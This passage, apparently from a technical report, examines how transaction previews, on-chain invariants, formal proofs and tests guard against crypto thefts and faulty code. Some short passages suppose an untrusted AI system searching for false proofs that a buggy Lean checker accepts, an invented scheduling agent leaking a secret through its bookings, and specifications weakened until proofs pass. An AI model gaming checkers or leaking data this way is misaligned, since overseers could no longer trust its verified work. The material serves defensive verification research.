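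Under this design, a provider could still supply true values but leave out some that the transaction needs. The planned solution is to check, after the run, that the transaction used only verified values. In the discussion below the proposal, a developer of another system suggests replacing the vote among providers with signatures from the computers that maintain Ethereum. An attacker would then have to break Ethereum's process of agreement, or forge a proof, to supply a false root.

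State proofs address a different weakness from the one at Bybit and Radiant. They ensure that *ŝ*, the guard's copy of the state, was accurate when it was copied. They don't protect against the device signing a different transaction, or the real state changing a few seconds later.

### The gap between check and use

Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* reports that one user lost 143.45 ETH, then worth about $460,000, in a transaction that the wallet had previewed as a small gain. The user had visited a fraudulent website that offered a small payment. The preview was correct when the wallet simulated the transaction, but the scammers changed their contract's data before the transaction ran, so it emptied the wallet.

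The interval between checking an action and executing it is the check-to-use gap. If the wallet simulates a transaction on the state after block *N* (a block is a batch of transactions) and the network runs it *k* blocks later, the preview and the real result are

*M*(*s*ₙ, *a*) and *M*(*s*ₙ₊ₖ, *a*)

The transaction *a* is the same in the simulation and the execution, and only the state differs, so comparing hashes would not reveal the problem. This can happen without an attacker, for example when the price on an exchange moves while the user is reading the preview. Contracts that could detect a simulator and behave differently inside it are a separate problem. Here the simulation was accurate for the state it used, but that state had changed by the time the transaction ran.

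According to SC Media's summary, Scam Sniffer advises refreshing previews as often as new blocks arrive, forcing a refresh when needed and warning users when a preview has expired. These steps shorten the time between preview and execution but cannot eliminate it, because the user still needs a moment to sign and other transactions can run first, even within the same block.

*OMNIINTENT* (2026) describes another approach, in which a system collects pending transactions, sorts them by the fees they offer and predicts which will be in the next block. It then simulates the user's transaction after several random variants of that block. If the transaction succeeds in most of them, the system sends it. Otherwise, it warns the user. This should help in busy markets, where the competing transactions are visible. It offers less protection against a scammer who changes the outcome with a transaction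 sent after the forecast.

A long gap between signing and execution also gives thieves time to prepare. On April 1, 2026, Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, lost about $285 million according to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), or $280 million according to Garcia (2026). A signed Solana transaction normally expires within minutes, but a feature called a durable nonce, meant for people who sign offline, lets it stay valid indefinitely. BlockSec concludes from the blockchain's records that the attackers tricked two of Drift's five authorised signers into approving transactions in advance. Drift changed its signers on March 27, which made the earlier signatures useless, but the attackers had replacements by March 30. Two days later they took control within seconds and withdrew the money in about 12 minutes.

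The approved transactions handed over control of the Drift platform, so a balance preview at signing would probably have shown no loss, as at Bybit. BlockSec recommends approvals that expire or that signers can revoke. It also recommends a timelock, a compulsory delay before an important change takes effect, as Trail of Bits did after the Bybit theft. Drift's delay was zero. A timelock lengthens the gap between signing and execution, but it gives the owners a chance to cancel a pending change if somebody is watching for it.

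The most direct way to deal with a changing state is to repeat the check when the transaction runs. MetaMask now does this for some accounts and calls it "enforced simulations". The wallet simulates the transaction before the user signs and attaches the expected result as a condition. If the real result differs, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, and the user loses only the network fee. The check makes every such transaction somewhat more expensive. In the case of the 143.45 ETH, the condition would have required a small gain, so the transaction that emptied the wallet would have failed.

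If the condition covers only the balance changes in the preview, a transaction like the one at Bybit would pass, because its real effect on balances was also zero. *EIP-7906* (Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues, 2025), which is still a draft, proposes a change to Ethereum that would let a contract inspect everything a transaction has altered, including stored data and code, and reject the outcome. A wallet could then refuse any transaction that replaced the address in slot 0, even if no money had moved yet.

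## Do rules enforced during a transaction stop real thefts?

The conditions a wallet attaches to a transaction protect the signer, but not a contract that holds other people's money. A thief who attacks the contract signs the transaction and has no reason to attach conditions. A contract can enforce its own rules on every transaction it receives, and such rules could have stopped many real thefts. However, most of the evidence comes from researchers who already knew how the thefts worked, and writing the right rule beforehand is much harder.

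### A check at the start and a check at the end

A contract can check an invariant as a precondition, which must hold when a function starts, or as a postcondition, which must hold when it ends. *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each from a real theft.

BeautyChain, a token on Ethereum, had a function that paid the same amount to several recipients. In simplified form, with the missing precondition added, it reads:

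```
function pay_each(recipients, value):
    count = number of recipients
    require value <= (2^256 - 1) / count     // precondition
    total = count * value
    require balance[sender] >= total
    subtract total from the sender's balance
    add value to each recipient's balance
```

The contract could store numbers up to 2²⁵⁶ − 1, and anything larger started again from zero. In April 2018, an attacker asked it to send 2²⁵⁵ tokens to each of two recipients. The total came to 2²⁵⁶, which the contract stored as 0, so a sender with no tokens passed the balance check. The contract then credited each recipient with the full amount. For two recipients, the precondition allows at most 2²⁵⁵ − 1 tokens each, one less than the attacker entered.

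The other example is ERC20TokenBank, which swapped one token for another of about equal value and lost $111,000 on a swap at a bad price:

```
function exchange(amount):
    received = swap(amount)
    require received >= 0.995 * amount       // postcondition
```

The contract can check how much it receives only after the swap has run, when the tokens have already moved. The check still works because a transaction is atomic, which means that if the condition fails, the blockchain discards every change the transaction has made, including the swap. The sender still pays a fee, even for the discarded changes (Bukov and Melnik, 2021, *EIP-3978*).

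Contracts often call one another. If a call fails, the calling contract can handle the failure and continue, according to *Expressions and Control Structures*, part of the manual for Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language. Ethereum then undoes only the failed call's changes, which is enough to protect the contract that enforced the rule.

A rule like this has no check-to-use gap, because the contract checks it against the state in which the transaction runs. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) applies the same idea to transactions proposed by AI agents, but so far only in the author's own test scenarios. Many contracts already enforce some rules. *Raven* (2025) categorizes the conditions that made past Ethereum transactions fail, which include deadlines, waiting periods between operations and caps on a token's supply.

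### Rules written after the theft

Bobadilla's team, at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, started from a public collection of working reconstructions of past thefts, 359 of them on Ethereum. For each theft they took on, two researchers separately wrote a rule, with a limit of eight hours per case. They could consult the contract's code, published analyses of the theft and the working exploit. This produced 28 rules, most of them one line long. The team then added each rule to its contract and ran both the reconstruction and the thief's original transaction against it. Every rule stopped both.

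Bobadilla and colleagues call this perfect score "a consequence of our ground truth protocol", because a rule entered the set only if it worked. They failed to write a working rule for another 25 thefts. If those were all the attempts, they succeeded in 28 of 53 cases, about half, even though they could study the exploit. They attribute the failures to limited time and limited knowledge of the contracts, so the original developers might have done better.

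The experiment shows that many thefts could each have been stopped by one short rule, but not that anyone would have thought of the rule in time. Eight of the rules concerned prices, six concerned token balances and supply, and four restricted who could call a function, so no single standard rule would have covered most cases.

The 28 thefts totaled about $1.07 billion, but around 97% of that came from BeautyChain and SmartMesh, two tokens exploited in the same month through similar arithmetic errors. Most of the other thefts were far smaller, and several involved less than $5,000.

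### Testing the rules on past transactions

A rule that blocks every transaction would also have stopped all 28 thefts. To find out what the rules would have done to ordinary users, the KTH team replayed the contracts' past transactions. Replay is a form of outcome simulation, here used to test a rule before anyone relies on it. For each transaction, the team's tool did the following:

1. It copied the blockchain as it stood one block earlier.
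2. It replaced the contract's code with the version that contained the rule.
3. It ran the earlier transactions in the same block, to recreate the exact state, and then the transaction itself.
4. It compared the outcome with a second run that used the original code without the rule. The comparison covered whether the transaction succeeded, which internal calls it made and what stored data it changed.

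The second run also had to match the blockchain's record. If it did not, the replay was unreliable and the team counted the result as inconclusive. This check kept simulation errors from being mistaken for the rule's effects.

Of 108,637 replayed transactions, 98.3% came out the same with the rule, 1.4% came out differently and 0.3% were inconclusive. Those percentages are a poor guide to a typical contract, because 93% of the replays came from BeautyChain and a token called grok, and the rules for those two changed only four results. Across the other 20 contracts with past transactions, 1,522 of 7,838 replays (19%) came out differently. Six of the 28 rules had no past transactions to test them on.

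The team examined the 1,526 changed results by hand:

| Reason for the change | Transactions | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| The rule was too strict for honest users | 969 | QTN, Yearn yDAI, HoppyFrog, Inverse Finance, grok |
| The user did something the design had not intended, without attacking | 467 | Nimbus, OMPx |
| The transaction was an earlier exploit or a rescue | 90 | Anyswap, APEMAGA, Opyn |

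The rule for Yearn's yDAI vault let only the vault's governors call a certain function. But an automated maintenance program also called it regularly, and the rule blocked 88 of 93 past calls, all of them legitimate. At Inverse Finance, the rule rejected any price more than 10% from a reference value, a limit that ordinary market swings often exceeded. The people in the middle row were mostly ordinary traders on Nimbus, whose faulty contract had accepted trades that its pricing formula should have ruled out. They would presumably have seen the block as a false alarm too.

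A developer who saw these results before launch could widen the price limit or add the maintenance program to the list of permitted callers. Replaying past transactions is therefore an easy way to find false alarms, as it was for the customer-service rules that NOMOS compiled. It is less useful for finding attacks that the rules miss, since past transactions contain only attacks already tried.

### Finding the rule beforehand

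Bobadilla and colleagues also ran three automatic tools that propose rules without knowing about the theft. Two, InvCon and InvCon+, look for conditions that held in a contract's past transactions. The third, *FLAMES* (Eshghie, Morello and colleagues, 2025), works from the code alone. FLAMES proposed at least one rule for every contract but recovered only 2 of the 28 rules, and the other two tools recovered none.

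This result may understate the tools' abilities. The team checked only whether a tool's output contained the handwritten rule, not whether a different rule from the same tool would also have stopped the theft. In their own test, Eshghie and colleagues inserted FLAMES's rules into 108 vulnerable contracts and blocked 22 of the exploits without disturbing normal use. That is a better rate than 2 in 28, but about four in five exploits still worked. FLAMES is also built on CodeLlama 7B, a small model from 2023, and current models may do much better.

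The way FLAMES learns suggests a more lasting problem. It was trained to fill in conditions that had been removed from real contracts. On 5,000 difficult examples, it restored the original condition or an equivalent one 44.5% of the time. This training teaches it what developers usually write, but the rule that would have prevented a theft is one that the contract's developers left out. One of its two successes in the KTH test was a very common type of rule, which lets only an account's owner destroy the tokens in it.

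Many useful rules also make sense for only one contract. For *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts (Extended Version)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 2,181 conditions from 63 audited projects and found that 1,098 were specific to one project. From the more general ones they derived 23 templates, such as "no withdrawal larger than *x*". Their tool, Trace2Inv, fills in the numbers from the contract's history.

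The theft from Harvest Finance in October 2020 shows why rules enforced during a transaction can work. Harvest took its prices from the exchange Curve. The thief borrowed a large sum and pushed up the price of the USDC token on Curve, then deposited 49.98 million USDC with Harvest and received too many shares. After restoring the price, the thief redeemed the shares for 50.30 million USDC. The thief did this three times in one transaction, which used more computation and withdrew more money than any earlier transaction with that contract. A limit based on earlier transactions would have stopped it, even if the developers had never considered price manipulation.

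Trace2Inv derived its rules from the first 70% of each contract's transactions and tested them on the remaining 30% and on 27 thefts. The best single rules blocked 18 thefts. A strict combination of rules blocked 23, with false alarms on 3.99% of harmless transactions, while a looser one blocked 20, with false alarms on 0.28%. Two apparent false alarms turned out to be unreported thefts.

One of the two best single rules capped the computation available to a transaction. It blocked 18 thefts, but Chen, Liu and colleagues judged that in 17 of them an attacker who knew about the cap could easily have avoided it. A rule that let only users' own accounts call the contract blocked 15 thefts and was harder to avoid, but it prevents developers from building on one another's services. Limits learned from a contract's history can't be set for a new contract, and they can go out of date. A learned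 price range blocked an average of 22.3% of later harmless transactions because prices had moved.

### Allowing only approved patterns of calls

Two years later, an overlapping team took an approach that needs no transaction history. In *Enforcing Control Flow Integrity on DeFi Smart Contracts*, Chen, Minwalla and colleagues (2026) compared 37 thefts from Ethereum finance projects with all the earlier transactions at the same projects. In 32 of them, the thief called the project's functions in a combination that no earlier transaction had used. Four more at first seemed to use a familiar combination but involved re-entrancy, in which an attacker's contract calls the victim's contract again before an earlier call has finished.

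Their system, CrossGuard, adds code to each function that reports when it starts and finishes. A separate guard contract assembles these reports into a pattern. If an attacker calls function D in the middle of function C, the pattern reads:

C starts → D starts → D ends → C ends

CrossGuard always allows a single, self-contained call. Unless an administrator has approved the pattern, it reverts a transaction when calls are nested through an outside contract, as here, or when one call reads data that an earlier call in the same transaction changed. The Harvest theft is an example of the second case, since each withdrawal depended on the deposit just before it.

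Configured once at deployment, CrossGuard blocked 35 of the 37 thefts, with an average false-alarm rate of 0.26%. It reached that rate by ignoring calls that are usually harmless, although the last two exceptions in the table each let one more theft through:

| Calls that CrossGuard ignores | Thefts blocked (of 37) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Those that are read-only by design | 37 | 3.26 |
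| Also those that turn out to leave the data unchanged | 37 | 3.03 |
| Also standard token transfers and approvals | 36 | 0.33 |
| Also those that do not depend on an earlier call | 35 | 0.26 |

False alarms are more common on busy platforms. CrossGuard would have blocked an average of 4.94% of recent transactions at Aave, Lido and Uniswap, three large platforms that many other services build on. That average would fall to 0.93% if administrators approved each new harmless pattern within a day. In one typical false alarm, at a smaller project, a helper contract deposited three kinds of token at once to save the user time. The extra code raises transaction fees by an average of 3.53% at the 37 projects and 7.52% at the large platforms.

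The figure of 35 out of 37 applies only to certain kinds of theft. The team left out attacks that needed just one simple call, because CrossGuard allows such calls by design. It would therefore not have stopped the BeautyChain theft, by far the largest in the KTH study. The team also assumed that the attacker has no administrator's powers, so CrossGuard does not address cases like Bybit, where authorised people signed the harmful transaction. The team designed CrossGuard after studying the same 37 thefts. None of its rules is specific to one theft, but a test on thefts the team had not seen would be more convincing.

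The researchers also considered whether thieves who knew about CrossGuard could have evaded it by splitting their attacks into several simple transactions. They judged that 31 of the 35 blocked thefts would still have failed. Eighteen needed the complex pattern itself. The other 13 needed a large amount of money, which thieves usually get from a flash loan, taken out and repaid within one transaction. Thieves who split the attack could not use a flash loan, so they would have to risk their own funds and compete with automated traders between steps. A rich enough thief might accept that risk, so the judgment is less certain for these 13.

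### An ordinary call at the wrong price

The September 2024 theft from Bedrock had almost no unusual structure to detect. Bedrock issued uniBTC, a token meant to be worth one bitcoin. A new contract let people buy uniBTC with ETH at a rate of one to one, although a bitcoin was worth more than 20 times as much as one ETH. According to Rekt's *Bedrock*, one attacker paid 30.8 ETH for 30.8 uniBTC and sold 28.8 of them for 27.8 WBTC, another token that tracks bitcoin.

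The harmful step was a single call to the function that any customer would use, with valid inputs and a genuine payment. CrossGuard allowed this call. To recognise the theft, a guard has to compare the amounts paid and received. At its strictest setting, CrossGuard blocked the thief's transaction, but only because the transaction also contained two routine token calls, which the thief could have made separately. That setting would also have blocked 15% of Bedrock's harmless transactions.

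The KTH team's rule requires the number of uniBTC issued to be smaller than the number of ETH paid. This stops the real attack on Bedrock, but a faulty contract that issued 0.9 uniBTC for each ETH would satisfy the rule and lose nearly as much money. A better rule would compare the exchange rate with a current market price from a source that is hard to manipulate. Bedrock is one of the six cases with no history to replay, so nobody knows how often the rule would have blocked honest customers.

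The flaw was easy to find by simulation. In *Bedrock vulnerability disclosure and actions*, the security company Dedaub reports that it discovered the flaw when the contract was less than two days old and confirmed it in a simulation at 16:00 UTC. Dedaub told Bedrock 27 minutes later. The first theft came at 18:28, and the thieves took about $2 million in total. The simulation had correctly predicted the harm almost two and a half hours in advance, but it could not block a transaction. To block transactions, Bedrock had to pause its contracts, which Rekt says took the company nearly four and a half hours.

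## What does a formal proof guarantee, and what does it leave out?

A formal proof guarantees that a program meets a stated condition in every run the proof covers, including runs nobody has tried. It guarantees nothing beyond that condition, and the guarantee holds only if the software and hardware around the program behave as the proof assumes.

A simulation can show that a program is faulty, as Dedaub's did with Bedrock's contract, but a thousand simulations without a loss would not have shown that the contract was safe.

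### One run and every run

BeautyChain's payment function fails only when the total is too large to store, so ordinary tests would have passed. The amount alone can take 2²⁵⁶ values, far too many to try. Once the function has the missing precondition, however, one line of algebra covers them all:

if value ≤ (2²⁵⁶ − 1) / count, then count × value ≤ 2²⁵⁶ − 1

The total therefore never wraps around to zero, whatever the sender enters. A formal proof is an argument like this one, written so precisely that a computer can check every step.

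*Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) describes an effort to prove that functions in the Rust programming language's standard library cannot misuse memory. The effort found no new memory flaws, probably because earlier testing had already caught them, but it did find missing safety labels and misleading documentation. Its main benefit was a stronger guarantee, since each proof covers all inputs within its scope rather than only those tried in testing.

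### What a guard can enforce by watching

Computer scientists call a run of a system a trace, meaning the sequence of states it passes through. A trace property is a set *P* of acceptable traces. A system with the set *T* of possible traces has the property if *T* ⊆ *P*, so that every run is acceptable. As Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain, every trace property combines a safety property and a liveness property:

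- A **safety property** rules out something bad. For example, the system never writes to the network after reading a file.
- A **liveness property** requires something good to happen eventually. For example, every request gets a response.

A run that violates a safety property does so within a finite number of steps, and no later step can repair the violation. A missing response can't be confirmed as a violation after any finite number of steps, because the response could still arrive.

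Schneider had used this distinction earlier to work out what a guard can enforce. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers monitors that observe a program's steps and stop the program when the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor has three limits:

1. It has to judge each run on its own, because it does not observe the others.
2. It cannot let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will repair it, because the program might stop first.
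3. It has to reject an unacceptable run after a finite number of steps.

A policy that fits these limits is a safety property, so no monitor of this type can enforce a policy that isn't one.

The rule against sending messages after reading a file needs a monitor with only two states. The monitor starts in "no file read", where it allows every step. Reading a file moves it to "file read", where it allows everything except sending messages.

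In practice, a safety property can replace some liveness properties. "No customer waits forever" is not enforceable, since a reply could still come after any wait, but it can be replaced by "no customer waits more than ten minutes", which is a safety property because the rule is definitely broken once a wait passes ten minutes. A guard still can't prevent that violation, because it can't stop time or force anyone to reply, and Schneider notes that no monitor can enforce some safety properties. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, refined the theory by separating actions that a guard can block from those it can only observe.

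Schneider's result applies only to monitors with no information beyond the steps so far. A guard that first runs a command in a sandbox also has information about one possible future. A theorem prover can analyse the program itself to prove facts about all its possible runs. Schneider left open how much more a guard could enforce with such information.

### A leak that no single run reveals

Suppose that a clinic's scheduling agent reads each patient's test result and books a follow-up appointment. The patient's employer can see the date but not the result. One version of the agent leaks the result through its choice of day, while another does not:

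| Version | Day booked after a positive result | Day booked after a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking | Tuesday | Thursday |
| Harmless | Tuesday | Tuesday |

In this invented case, a guard that checks a single booking for Tuesday cannot distinguish the two versions, because both make the same booking. Detecting that the booking depends on the secret requires comparing runs with different test results.

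Clarkson and Schneider call a condition on a system's whole set of runs a hyperproperty. A trace property is a set of acceptable runs, but a hyperproperty *H* is a set of acceptable systems, so the test is *T* ∈ *H* instead of *T* ⊆ *P*. One hyperproperty for keeping secrets is:

for all *t* and *t*′ in *T*: if *t* and *t*′ start out looking the same to an outsider, they go on looking the same

The leaking scheduler breaks this rule because a run with a positive result and a run with a negative one look the same to the employer at the start but end with different days.

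In principle, a guard could also cause a leak by blocking harmless actions. Removing some of a system's runs can never break a safety property, because the remaining runs were already acceptable, but it can break secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing among the three unpredictably. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Without the first two options, the system always outputs the secret.

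A monitor that checks each run on its own can still prevent leaks by enforcing a stricter rule than necessary, as FORGE does, but it then also blocks some messages that reveal nothing.

A tester could expose the leaking scheduler by running it twice and changing only the patient's test result. Even if the two runs matched, the scheduler could still leak another patient's result, and a proof could rule that out. Clarkson and Schneider show that when every violation involves at most a fixed number of runs, a proof can use invariants, much as it would for an ordinary safety property.

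### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, from 1951, shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. The theorem applies to what a program does, not to its text, so a guard can easily check whether a script contains the letters `rm`, but it cannot decide for every possible script whether running it would ever delete the user's files.

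No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether running it will delete the user's files. Suppose one could. For any program *p* that deletes nothing, we could build a new program that runs *p* and then deletes the user's files. The new program deletes the files exactly when *p* finishes, so the algorithm would reveal whether *p* ever finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for all programs.

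The theorem still leaves several useful options:

- People can prove a property of one particular program, often by adding hints for the proof tool.
- A tool can reject whatever it cannot analyse, as LeanGuard does, at the cost of false alarms.
- A language can be so limited that the questions have computable answers. Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, is an example. A tool can decide whether two sets of Cedar policies allow exactly the same requests, and it produces a differing request if they do not.

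The theorem also allows a guard to run a script for a minute and record what it deletes, since that answers a question about one run.

### Bugs in verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several cooperating computers, which in these cases keep copies of the same data. The team read and tested the code for more than eight months and found 16 bugs.

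| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | An assertion repeated a condition that the program had just tested, so it could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | The build tool accepted a program as verified when the prover had crashed |
| Unverified code around the verified part | 11 | A server erased its old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk |

Nine of the 11 bugs in unverified code could crash or hang a server. Many came from false assumptions about the outside world. For example, Verdi's code relied on a single network read returning a whole request, and Chapar's relied on no message arriving twice.

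The other specification bug was in IronFleet. Networks sometimes deliver the same request twice. IronFleet's server discarded the duplicates, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. If the requests were payments, the altered server could have charged a customer twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew about this gap and that their definition of correct behaviour did not cover duplicates, and they added a comment saying so.

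The bug in the build tool was even simpler. The tool stopped reading the verifier's output at the line that counted errors. When the prover crashed, that line could still report no errors, and the crash message came later. The tool would then approve any program, even one that asserted something false. The prover did crash, because IronFleet's package contained incompatible library files.

The team searched specifically for bugs in the verified protocols, the rules that keep the computers in agreement, and found none. It found 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports from four mature, unverified systems. The comparison is rough, since the unverified systems were larger and had far more users. But there is good reason to expect a difference, because a bug in verified code survives only if a mistake in the specification or the verifier hides it.

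In a newer case, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression library, and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes how a developer had a Claude agent fuzz the library, running it on huge numbers of random or malformed inputs, without telling the agent that the code was verified. In about 105.8 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs outside it. The first was in the unverified code for reading archives, which crashed on a tiny file labeled as containing an enormous amount of data. The second was in the support code beneath every Lean program, where a calculation of memory size could wrap around to a small number, much as BeautyChain's total did.

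### How Cedar combines proofs with random tests

Cedar's developers planned for the gap between a proof and the finished product. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit applies and no prohibition does. Unlike LeanGuard, it ignores a rule if evaluating it causes an error, so an error in a prohibition could let through a request that should have been blocked. Cedar therefore has a validator that checks policies beforehand for mistakes, such as a misspelled field name, that could cause certain errors.

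Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe the process:

1. They wrote a simple working model of Cedar in Lean, 1,673 lines long.
2. They proved properties of the model in another 5,714 lines. One is that a prohibition always overrides a permit, and another is that a policy accepted by the validator never causes a type error.
3. They wrote the version that customers use in Rust. It has 15,693 lines, partly because it is optimised and produces helpful error messages.
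4. They generated millions of random policies and requests, ran them through both versions and investigated every disagreement.
5. They tested other properties of the Rust code directly, such as whether printing a policy and reading it back produces the same policy.

| Method | Bugs found |
|---|---|
| Proofs about the Lean model | 4 |
| Random comparison of the Rust code with the model | 10 |
| Random tests of other properties of the Rust code | 11 |

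The tests covered much more code than the small model used in the proofs, including parts that the team had not modelled. These counts therefore do not show that testing works five times as well as proof.

Proof also exposed a bug that kept the validator from ever finishing on certain inputs. Lean requires a proof that each function terminates, and the team noticed the bug while writing that proof. The random tests ran for six hours a day on each target but had almost no chance of generating an input that triggered it. Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that the tests missed. Three, including this one, needed inputs that the generator didn't happen to produce. Three involved malformed policies or schemas, which the generator did not systematically create, and three were in functions that no test called.

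The comparison also revealed mistakes in the model, which served as the specification. The model wrongly rejected `::`, a valid network address. The two versions also measured text length in different units, and the team dropped that feature as too confusing for users. Comparing the versions can reveal mistakes in the specification as well as the code, but not mistakes that both share.

*Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (2026) reports a similar test of a permission system for AI agents. On the 188th random case, the specification allowed an agent to run a command but the real system refused. One part of the system used a name for the permission that another part did not recognise. Each part worked correctly on its own, so testing them separately had not revealed the problem.

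### When the proof checker is wrong

A checked proof is only as reliable as the program that checks it. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two serious bugs in the kernel, the core of Lean's proof checker. Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). A specially written program could use that bug to make Lean accept any statement as a theorem, including a false one.

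An invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers, revealed the other bug. Ramana Kumar produced the disproof with AI assistance and published it on July 25, and Lean accepted it. skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' explanation that the kernel had skipped a check on an unusual kind of data type. The developers had a fix within an hour of receiving a report on July 28. The false proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker, because of an unrelated bug in that version. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) recommends that anyone who may receive deliberately false proofs update both programs.

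In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented another false proof that Lean accepted. This proof exploited a flaw in a function that cuts up text, not a flaw in the kernel.

These bugs are a small concern for a team checking its own honest proofs. The Collatz proof, for instance, had to bypass Lean's ordinary input checks, which would have caught the error. The danger is greater when an untrusted AI system writes both the program and its proof, since it may search for any output that the checker accepts. Adding a second, independent checker helps, because the author of a false proof then needs a bug in both checkers.

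Researchers also test verification tools by fuzzing them. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that randomly generated C programs led to about fifty fixes in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C code. Fuzzing also revealed errors in commercial tools that companies rely on to approve chip designs. The paper nevertheless questions how much danger such bugs pose in practice.

### Does the specification match the intention?

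Even a flawless proof checker verifies only the theorem it is given, so a person still has to judge whether that theorem is the right one. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list, with a specification that requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

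*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a mistake of this type in security software that AI agents wrote and proved. One component implemented FrodoKEM, a method for exchanging encryption keys. The specification fixed a value at two bits, which is right for the smallest version but wrong for the larger ones. The proofs succeeded, and the code even passed the standard tests for the smallest version. Only tests with known correct answers for the larger versions exposed the error.

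AI systems increasingly write specifications as well as code, and they can be misled by the code they are specifying. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list but returns the first. An AI system might write the condition "the result is a number from the list", which is true but too weak to catch the bug, or "the result is the first number", which treats the bug as the intended behavior. The faulty program would pass verification against either condition.

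Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, found both problems in a study of 1,403 short C programs, of which 903 were wrong. They gave language models each program and its written requirement, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked for a specification. Some of the specifications let wrong programs pass, and better prompting did not fully solve this. The specifications were also less useful for spotting wrong programs than HoarePrompt, a method in which a model reasons about the code in ordinary language. The programs were written for programming-contest problems, which usually have clear requirements, and a company's refund policy would probably leave more room for error.

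Amster and colleagues tested whether a model can detect when a specification differs from its requirement. Their tool, also called claimcheck, has one model translate the specification into plain English without seeing the requirement. Another model then compares the translation with the requirement. In one example, the requirement was to remove the first element of a list, but the translation described removing the last.

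For each method, the next table shows the average of the percentage of faithful specifications it accepted and the percentage of faulty ones it flagged. Guessing would score about 50. The baseline is a single model that sees both texts, with or without a list of common errors and harmless rewordings.

| Language of the specification | Single model | Single model with list | claimcheck |
|---|---|---|---|
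| Lean | 79.7 | 83.2 | 87.9 |
| Isabelle | 81.5 | 85.3 | 91.3 |
| Rocq | 79.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 |
| Dafny | 84.0 | 88.9 | 93.1 |

Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. On Lean, claimcheck flagged only 88.4% of faulty specifications, compared with 95.9% for the single model with the list, so it missed about one in nine. The main experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and claimcheck's advantage nearly disappeared with the strongest judge the team tried. All 182 faulty Dafny specifications in the benchmark had passed verification because the benchmark's creators required it, so the figure does not show how often verified specifications are wrong in practice.

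For access rules written in the Cedar language, a computer can determine whether two policies are equivalent. *AutoCedar* (2026) uses this check to compare AI-written policies with reference policies for 200 cases. A model that wrote the policy directly matched the reference in 66.0% of cases. With AutoCedar, which sets the intended result first and sends each failure back to the model for repair, 89.0% matched. The other 22 policies would allow or deny at least one request differently from the reference. The comparison requires a correct reference policy, which a company writing its first rules does not have.

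A team without a reference can test the specification itself. Fonseca and colleagues put bugs into a verified program to see whether verification would fail. If the altered program still passes, as IronFleet's did without its protection against duplicates, the specification is probably missing a condition. They also proved that IronFleet's specification let a counter reach any value after a single operation, which nobody would want. Running a specification on concrete examples can also reveal errors. *AfterVibe* (2026) cites a benchmark, Verus-SpecGym, in which this method caught errors that a language model acting as judge had missed.

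Teams are most tempted to change a specification when a proof fails shortly before a release. They can then repair the program or weaken the specification until the proof passes. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) warns that weakening the specification can look like ordinary engineering judgement, and recommends that teams review specification changes as carefully as code changes.

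## What do passing tests show about code written by AI?

Passing tests show that a program gave the expected results on the chosen test inputs. That is weaker evidence than a proof over all inputs, but most projects have tests and few have proofs. Tests can also serve as a guard on a coding agent, because a failed test can block the agent's action of adding new code to a project.

A test suite mixes the two kinds of check. Like an outcome simulation, it runs the code, usually in a sandbox. Like a conformance check, it compares the results with expectations that someone declared in advance. With inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and expected results *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, a program *f* passes if

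*f*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ for every *i* from 1 to *n*

The requirement usually covers all valid inputs, not just these *n*. A test suite can mislead by leaving out an input on which the program fails or by including a wrong expected result.

### A function that passes every listed case

Suppose an agent has to write a function that recognises leap years. This invented example shows its code and the project's three tests:

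```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0        # true if 4 divides the year

assert is_leap(2024) == True
assert is_leap(2023) == False
assert is_leap(2000) == True
```

The function passes all three tests, which together run every line of it. But it incorrectly returns `True` for 2100. A year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The suite includes 2000, but that year is divisible by 400, so testing it doesn't reveal the error.

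If the person who wrote the tests also believed that every fourth year is a leap year, they might have added `is_leap(2100) == True`. The faulty function would then pass the tests, and a correct one would fail.

### Recounting the benchmark scores

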